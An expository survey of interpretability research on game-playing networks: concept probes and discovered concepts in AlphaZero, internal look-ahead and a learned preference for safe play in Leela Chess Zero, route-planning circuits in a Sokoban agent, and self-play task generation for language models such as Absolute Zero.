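AlphaZero learned chess only from its own games. If its network contains ideas that chess players also use, such as king safety, those ideas cannot have come from human play. AlphaZero is therefore a good test of whether a system has to learn from people before people can understand it. It also plays better than any human, so its network may contain ideas that players do not yet have but could learn.

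In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's chess network. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They trained the network for a million steps, saved copies along the way and studied it without its tree search.

### Probing for chess concepts

In this study, a concept is any function that turns a chess position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others score king safety or piece mobility. The researchers took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of the conventional engine Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves.

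The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every concept, at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many points in the network's training. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that made it rely on only a few of the block's 16,384 activations. They then tested it on new positions and scored it on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

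The scores for one concept form a *what–when–where plot*, a grid with training time on one axis and depth in the network on the other. The grid includes two controls, the raw input and the network at step 0, when its weights are random. As a third control, the researchers replaced the concept with random numbers, and the probes scored zero everywhere.

Many concepts scored low on the first two controls, and their scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly, mostly within the first ten blocks. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth block predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with a score above 0.75. A second training run produced similar plots.

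Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to read anywhere in the network. Others, including threats, became readable in the early blocks and then less readable in later ones. The later blocks may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%.

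To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues used them to predict its value output:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a concept's score, each w is that concept's weight, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the only concepts were the differences between the two players' counts of each piece, after about 128,000 training steps the weights approached the piece values taught in chess books. With a wider set of concepts, material was among the first to matter, while king safety, threats and mobility didn't gain substantial weight until about 32,000 steps.

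### Openings and Kramnik's reading of the games

AlphaZero's choice of first move became less varied with training, while human players' choices became more varied over the centuries. The untrained network gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, which corresponds to an uncertainty of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. After training, the average was 2.86 bits. In human games recorded between 1400 and 1800, the figure was 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone started by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play.

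This comparison has limits. In a longer 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that the early human sample had 135 games. Those games also come from many fairly experienced players, while AlphaZero's record follows a single learner from its first random moves.

Separate training runs also produced networks that favoured different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black's third move is usually either a knight move (the Berlin defence) or a pawn move on the edge of the board. Two of four runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. Many experts now consider the two moves equally good. A high probability for one move in a single trained network is therefore weak evidence that the alternative is worse.

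Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between copies of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. In his view, the first copy had only a crude grasp of material and the second a solid one. The third understood king safety better, and the fourth was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. The weights in the value formula suggest the same order, with material learned before king safety.

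He also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before slower positional play. The researchers tested this with 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones for each pair of copies. The 64,000-step copy led the 32,000-step copy by 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. The next copy led the 64,000-step copy by 152 and 123 points, respectively. The differences between the tactical and positional leads are small, and the preprint calls them circumstantial evidence.

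### What the probes can miss

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. McGrath and colleagues therefore also split each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns without labels. They could interpret a few, including one that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later blocks, which are closest to AlphaZero's decision.

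Correlated concepts are another problem, because a probe for one concept may instead detect something that usually accompanies it. Testing on new positions does not help if the two also occur together there. Editing a position may not separate them either. For example, if a queen is under attack but also shields its own king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so the edit changes two concepts.

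The researchers did not edit the activations. They point out that doing so might put the network into a state it never normally reaches and make its later calculations incoherent. Their results therefore show that these concepts can be read from the activations, but not that AlphaZero uses them to choose moves.

A low score may also mean that the network lacks the concept, spreads it over too many activations for the probe to capture, or judges the position differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues found an example of the last among the largest errors of the probe that predicts Stockfish's overall score. White could capture Black's queen in all 12 of these positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. Stockfish's search follows such exchanges to the end, so its evaluation function can ignore them. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account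 for them itself.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that nobody had defined. They represented each concept as a vector with one number for each activation in a layer. To find these vectors without human labels, they used AlphaZero's tree search, which produces the line of play it prefers and worse lines that it rejected.

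The vector should give the preferred line a higher score than the rejected one after every move:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the better and worse lines. v · z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching number in v. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero.

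Suppose a layer has two activations, which are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the better line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 2) in the worse one. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so suppose the better line must also lead by at least 1 at each step. The vector (1, 1) gives leads of 1 and 2. The vector (0.5, 0) gives leads of 1 and 1, and its entries have a much smaller total, so the method chooses it. The resulting concept depends only on the first activation.

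Schut and colleagues added conditions by comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because ideas learned late in training seemed more likely to be new to people.

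Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They collected positions that fit the concept and used some of them to train a student, an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They then tested the student on the rest and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
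- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main patterns in AlphaZero's activations on human games, and then from the patterns on its own games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

Neither filter guarantees a distinct new idea. Students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so some of the concept's positions may be good for general training. The novelty score compares samples of games as AlphaZero's network encodes them, so an idea that rarely appears in such a sample could score as novel even if a grandmaster already knows it.

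### Testing four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they tried about four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never named or described the concepts to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

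| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, by one to five puzzles each. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, the counts above imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

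The study had no control group, so it cannot rule out explanations for the players' improvement other than learning the concepts. The third set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned from the second phase that the answer was often a quiet, surprising move, and looked for such moves in every puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility but think experienced grandmasters are less prone to it, since they routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious. A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts before taking the same final test would help to test these explanations. The researchers call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

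One concept shows how hard the ideas are to describe. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king.

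The grandmaster missed both ideas, but went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two. Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what the two plans have in common. They compared the vector with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which are too general to define the concept. People may therefore be able to learn something from a network's internal vector that neither they nor the researchers can state as a rule.

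### Evidence from professional Go

There is far more data from professional Go, though again no control group. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, the researcher Marc Lanctot cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players had improved because of the creative moves of superhuman programs.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined how professional playing style changed from 1980 to 2026. They measured *tension*, which is high when one move can affect the fate of many groups and contested areas at once. They calculated it by placing random extra stones on the board and using KataGo to estimate which areas changed owners together.

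Tension in professional Go games began rising around 2008, when Go programs were improving but were still far below the best professionals. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its old level. Tension was higher after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 than before it, and closer to the level in games between strong neural networks. AlphaGo cannot have started the rise, although it may have accelerated it.

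Beginners' games have more tension than experts' games, so higher tension does not necessarily mean better play. Professionals also made more errors as fights accumulated in the middle of the game. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to play more complex positions, but that these positions are still harder for people than for engines.

### Putting strategies into words and rules

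The grandmasters in the chess study had to infer each idea from examples, but other researchers try to state the strategy itself. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues write chess strategies as logical rules. For example, their vocabulary can define a fork as a move after which the moved piece attacks two enemy pieces.

Krishnan and colleagues' system learned such rules from 1,297 moves in beginners' online games. On 100 new examples, the rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, as measured with Stockfish. Random play is a weak baseline, and the rules describe how beginners play rather than a strong engine's knowledge. The researchers leave for future work whether reading the rules makes anyone a better player.

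In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) describe engines' strategies in ordinary sentences and give these descriptions to human players and language models. They found the approach promising, but descriptions that used only general concepts had limits. Descriptions also need to be tested on positions outside the expected line of play, because an opponent may not follow it. They warn against relying on language models instead of people to evaluate the descriptions.

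A language model can explain a bad move fluently, so *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) sets three requirements. The recommended move should be close to the best, the explanation should support it by analysing the alternatives, and the text should be coherent and contain few invented facts.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) looks for what becomes true after an engine's preferred move but not after an alternative. Explanations from eight language models often relied on superficial features of the position. The paper's method, BinProp, finds reusable concepts and builds explanations from them. Its test measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones in general, not whether the engine used that idea. An explanation could therefore teach a player something useful and still be wrong about why the engine chose the move.

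## Look-ahead inside game-playing networks

AlphaZero's search program looks ahead one move at a time, and a person can list every position it examined. The network that guides the search leaves no such list, but such networks also play well without search. They may only recognise patterns in the current position, such as a knight that can attack a king and a queen at once, or they may also have learned to work out future moves internally. Either could produce good moves, so researchers have to examine the network's activations to tell which is happening.

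### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an openly available chess engine that trains and plays much like AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed Leela's search program and studied only the policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The final score for a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves in the lists for the squares they involve.

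A bot using a slightly smaller version of the network, with no search, reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best humans. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) advise against calling such networks "grandmaster-level", because the evidence comes from fast online games and matches between engines.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not, because simple pattern recognition was less likely to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, h4 is the landing square of the third move.

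### Three tests for future moves

**Swapping activations.** In *activation patching*, researchers replace some of a network's activations with those from a slightly different input. In this study, the researchers altered each puzzle, for example by moving one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle with the activations for one square in one layer taken from the altered version. If this made Leela much less likely to choose the winning move, that square held information Leela needed.

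The researchers measured the effect as the change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

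An attention head computes, for every pair of squares, how much information one receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links. In one head in layer 12, the link from the third move's landing square to the first move's was often unusually strong. Cutting that link lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

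Other heads connect squares according to how a piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's landing square, which should hide what it would attack from there. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, blocking the moving piece's heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect.

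The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the activations, given the first move. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela was right 15% of the time.

Any one of these results could have another explanation. For example, the landing square of a mating move is often near the king, so it might matter to a crude judgement of king safety. But that would not explain why cutting a single link between the two landing squares has such a large effect, or why cutting the heads for the right piece does more damage than cutting the others.

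The evidence is strongest for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles but only 47% of the original ones. In the other puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and cutting the special link in layer 12 did less than cutting the head's other links. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

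*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer and alternative lines. The fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of five-move puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly. A probe could also predict the seventh move's landing square better than chance, but not accurately. In puzzles with two promising lines, altering squares that mattered to one line often made Leela switch to the other, as one would expect if the network represents both.

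The part of a network that handles a tactic may also change with its input. The chess network Maia-3 receives a position and a rating, and imitates human players of that rating. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most lay deeper in the network for every type of move he measured. For knight forks, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. A researcher who had located the fork calculation at one rating could therefore look in the wrong place at another, even though the weights were the same.

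### Reading a move from every layer

Patching and probing show whether a network represents future moves, while the *logit lens* shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after an earlier layer. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers, and a final stage turns the finished list into an output. The logit lens applies that final stage to the unfinished list. For Leela, this gives a full set of move probabilities after every layer.

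Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the method to Leela in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and played versions of the network stopped at different layers against each other. The complete network was rated 2,268. The rating was 993 when stopped after layer 5 and 1,082 after layer 10, so the middle layers added little playing strength. It then rose to 1,670 at layer 13, the second-to-last.

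The top-ranked move could change several times between the early layers and the final output. In one puzzle, captures ranked highest in the early layers, a check at layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output.

The researchers found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. They selected these puzzles for difficulty in the same way as Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, to ensure that the network could follow the winning line after it had begun. In 45.6% of the puzzles, that line ended in checkmate.

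A middle layer could have found the winning move by luck, since the network makes a new choice after each of its 15 layers. The researchers therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect.
- Cutting the link in layer 12 lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, it did more than cutting all the head's other links.
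- A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved.

Look-ahead therefore still worked and supported the winning move, but something later in the network outweighed it. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the final layer's last calculation.

### A preference for safe play

Most of the forgotten solutions were aggressive. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela instead chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safety. To test this, they calculated how much each layer's choices would change a concept c, such as king safety, on average:

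Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after move m) − c(before)]

Here π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and the concept scores come from Stockfish. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 20. The average change is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. The early and middle layers gave more weight to attacking the opponent's king and making threats, while the later layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

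The researchers then shifted the activations to counter these preferences, using a direction calculated from ordinary positions rather than puzzles. The best setting weakened layer 13's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and with it Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

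This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it does not show that the push works only by removing that preference. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The push may work partly by making Leela more aggressive in puzzles where the aggressive move is usually right. Sandmann and colleagues do not explain how the network implements the preference, and they ran the causal tests on only one network.

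Training on the forgotten puzzles would have rewarded the right answer, not this preference. Leela learns to imitate the results of a search rather than to solve puzzles, so the researchers ran the training search on these positions. It gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The positions probably never occurred in training, and a habit that works in ordinary games carried over to them.

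Removing that habit completely could make Leela worse at chess. On puzzles that Leela already solved, its final layer guided the search better than the layer before it. Miłosz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a newer Leela network. Training it on puzzles alone produced the study's largest gains on tactics but lowered its rating in play by about 260 points.

Training through self-play without search worked better, raising accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9% without reducing playing strength. The original network ranked the winning move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. The extra training recovered only solutions to which the original network had already assigned a reasonably high probability.

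These failures limit what a researcher can predict from an algorithm found inside a network. Someone who ran the three look-ahead tests on a forgotten puzzle would find that Leela represents the winning line and that its activations support the first move. They might reasonably but wrongly predict that Leela will play that move. To predict the move correctly, they also need to know what else contributes to the output and how strongly.

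### Tracing the case for each move

One way to find these other contributions is to break every layer into smaller parts. A *sparse replacement layer* is a second model that learns to reproduce what one layer of the network does, while using only a few of its many *features* at a time. For the part of a layer that processes each square separately, the calculation is:

z = the K largest values of (W₁x + b₁), with the rest set to zero
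ŷ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the layer's input, z holds the features, and ŷ approximates the layer's output. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ are learned. Because few features are active at once, each is more likely to have a meaning a person can recognise. A similar method splits the attention heads into features that carry information between squares.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such replacements for every layer of a newer Leela network. To trace a candidate move, they switch off each active feature and record how much the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and measure how switching off an earlier one affects the later ones. The result is a *pathway*, a diagram of the features that raise or lower the move's probability.

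In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move 28.8%, but gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7. The pathway for the checkmate includes two sensible considerations:

- **Support from a bishop.** Features in three layers carry the information that White's bishop on d3 also controls h7. Blocking the links from d3 to h7 lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%. A stronger push against all three features lowered it to 0.7%.
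- **The reach of Black's rook.** Another feature marks squares that the rook defends, and h7 is not one of them. When the researchers copied this feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability fell to 9.3%.

The network's failure to choose the checkmate depends on White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. The probability that the network chooses the checkmate rises to 91.7% if the pawn is removed, and to 90.6% if the pawn stays but the feature that detects it is switched off. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network puts too much weight on defence. They suggest that, with the pawn there, it treats White's queen as protected and gives less weight to an attack on its king.

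The evidence is weaker for this explanation than for the pawn's influence. Switching off the pawn detector is almost the same as removing the pawn, so the similar result is unsurprising. When the researchers changed a feature related to whether the queen is protected, the probability of the checkmate rose by only 3.6 percentage points. Moving a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by 3.2 points. Both effects are much smaller than the 62-point effect of switching off the pawn detector.

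The pathways for the network's first- and second-choice moves had little in common. On average, the 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by 7%, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and 13.7% when both moves used the same piece. Random sets would overlap by about 0.2%. This suggests that Leela assesses different moves largely in parallel, but it does not show how far ahead Leela looks when assessing each one.

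### How well the descriptions fit

A pathway is useful only if its features are labelled correctly. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the replacement layers averaged 4.15 for the parts of the network that process squares separately and 3.73 for attention, compared with 2.05 for Leela's ordinary units.

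Lin and colleagues also turned some descriptions into rules that a program could check. *Precision* is the share of a feature's activations that fit its description. *Recall* is how often the feature is active in cases that fit the description.

| Description of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| The player's own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
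| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check that will cost a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat of immediate checkmate by the opposing queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The starting square of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

When the last feature is active, it usually marks the starting square of the preferred move, but it is inactive for more than 98% of such squares, so its description is much too broad. The researchers suggest that the network splits many ideas into narrower ones, each with its own feature, and that their rules don't capture these distinctions.

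When the checkmate-threat feature switches on, a reader can make a reasonable guess about the position. But because recall is low, if the feature stays off, the reader can't conclude that there is no threat or that the network has missed one. The descriptions also cover only a selection of features that the researchers could interpret. Others remained unclear, partly because a replacement layer does not reproduce the original perfectly.

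### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have gone further with a smaller network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone, without a search program or any training to predict the next position. It runs its three layers three times before every move and carries its activations over to the next move. Earlier researchers had suspected that it planned, partly because it solved more levels when they gave it extra time before its first move.

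Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose what to do. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board itself.

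When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some ran into an obstacle and then changed, which suggests that the network was evaluating them. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, even though the board had not changed.

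To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and point towards the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. Edits to the route of a box worked in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for random edits. In the first layer, the box edits worked in only 56.2% of trials, compared with 31.5% for random edits.

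These levels were simple, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and tested it on hard levels. Their probe predicted the direction of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Using the probe to change a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted success in any of them. For the player's own movements, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

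The agent also sometimes walked in circles before making an irreversible push. Its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times, so the circling seems to give the network time to finish planning.

### How the plan grows

Probes can read a plan without showing how the network builds it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) finds much of that mechanism in the network's weights. The network has 96 *channels*, each holding one number per square. In many of them, a high number means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction, so a person can read the plan without a probe.

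The network builds a route for a box in four stages:

1. **Start.** It activates the channels for suitable directions next to the boxes and targets.
2. **Extend.** Fixed weights copy the activation to the next square in the same direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker weights make the route turn, so it tends to go straight where it can.
3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it, which erases the blocked part and lets another route develop.
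4. **Choose.** If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

The weights in the second stage encode the rule that pushing a box right moves it one square right. The network learned this part of Sokoban's transition function without being trained to predict the next position.

The researchers identified 59 channels that hold routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing it in a random 37 of them lowered the rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights that make directions compete left both routes active.

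Reading the channels directly also made edits more reliable. Editing the channels for the player's movement changed its next action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on the earlier probe. The researchers explain that a probe also picks up channels that accompany the plan without affecting the action, so editing along the probe's direction changes those channels too.

Whether this counts as search depends on how the network evaluates its routes. The 2024 study defines search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It found no such values, so it tentatively concluded that the network does not search. The later study found competing routes and a way of choosing between them, but the numbers in the channels do not record a route's length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The shorter route usually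 wins because it connects the box to the target first. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

### How complete the accounts are

The Sokoban account is the most complete. Because it comes from the network's weights, it describes a process that applies to every level, while a pathway through Leela describes one move in one position. The researchers also used it to predict that strengthening the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 would keep longer routes stable, and with that change the network solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks.

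Even so, they describe their work as a partial explanation. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the channels outside the route group still did some damage. The Sokoban network was also much easier to explain than Leela. It has 1.29 million parameters, about one eightieth as many as the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, and its channels follow the layout of the board.

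Jenner and colleagues located information about future moves inside Leela and some of the links that carry it, but did not find the full procedure. Sandmann and colleagues showed where in the network the right answer often loses out to another move, but gave no rule for predicting which puzzles this will happen on. Lin and colleagues cover every layer, but their labels are uneven and their detailed explanations concern individual positions.

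Automated research may speed up this work, though deeper explanations are still the hardest part. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the trained Sokoban network to a team of six language-model agents without internet access and asked them whether the network made plans. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings of Bush and colleagues, whose study Chung had also worked on. The language models may have been trained on that study, although other research systems using the same models recovered at most 19.2%. The agents were good at finding what to probe for but less successful at changing the plans or explaining how they formed, and they did not discover that the network plans both forward and backward.

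## Self-play in language models and the reading of their written reasoning

In board games, self-play works because the rules decide who has won. A maths or programming question has no opponent, and normally a person has to supply the correct answer. Since 2025, researchers have adapted self-play to language models in two main ways: a model sets tasks for itself and a program checks its answers, or copies of a model play zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, which AlphaZero's network cannot do. A person can read this reasoning, but it may be hard to follow or wrong about what produced the answer.

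### Tasks that a program can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model in two roles. As the *proposer*, it writes a short Python program and an input. Python runs the program twice to make sure that the result does not change, and records the output. As the *solver*, the model sees part of this record and has to supply the rest. There are three kinds of task:

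- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that makes the program produce a given output;
- write a program from a short description and some examples, which Python then tests on examples the solver has not seen.

The solver's reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct and properly formatted. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

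reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts. If two succeed, r is 0.25 and the proposer receives 0.75. The proposer receives nothing if all eight succeed, because the task was too easy, or if all eight fail, because the task may be impossible.

Zhao and colleagues say that this formula favours moderately difficult tasks, although its highest reward here, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. The two are consistent because the solver often fails a very hard task all eight times, which earns the proposer nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. That is 0.29 when p is 5%, 0.65 when it is 25%, and 0.50 when it is 50%. The proposer therefore does best, on average, with tasks that the solver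 gets right about a quarter of the time.

One run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model with seven billion parameters. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on maths tests, although every training task was about code. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best similar model trained on human-written tasks. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with three billion parameters to 13.2 with fourteen billion. The "zero data" in the paper's title applies only to this last stage of training, because all these models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

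Training the proposer mattered less than training the solver. In a control experiment with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the model still proposed tasks but was trained only on solving them. Its average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method, so training only the solver produced 5.6 points of the full method's 7.0-point gain.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tested the proposer's reward more thoroughly. Equally difficult tasks can teach different things, so CompassPlay estimates what the solver would learn from each one. For each new task, it calculates the small change to the model's weights that would make a correct solution more likely, and it does the same for a set of reference tasks. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

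| Training method | Coding average | Maths average |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only, one run | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's proposer reward, three runs | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay, three runs | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero's reward improved coding slightly but did not improve maths. CompassPlay did best on both, but its maths average had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs, about as large as its lead. It also needs some outside data for its reference tasks, which were 32 maths problems with worked solutions.

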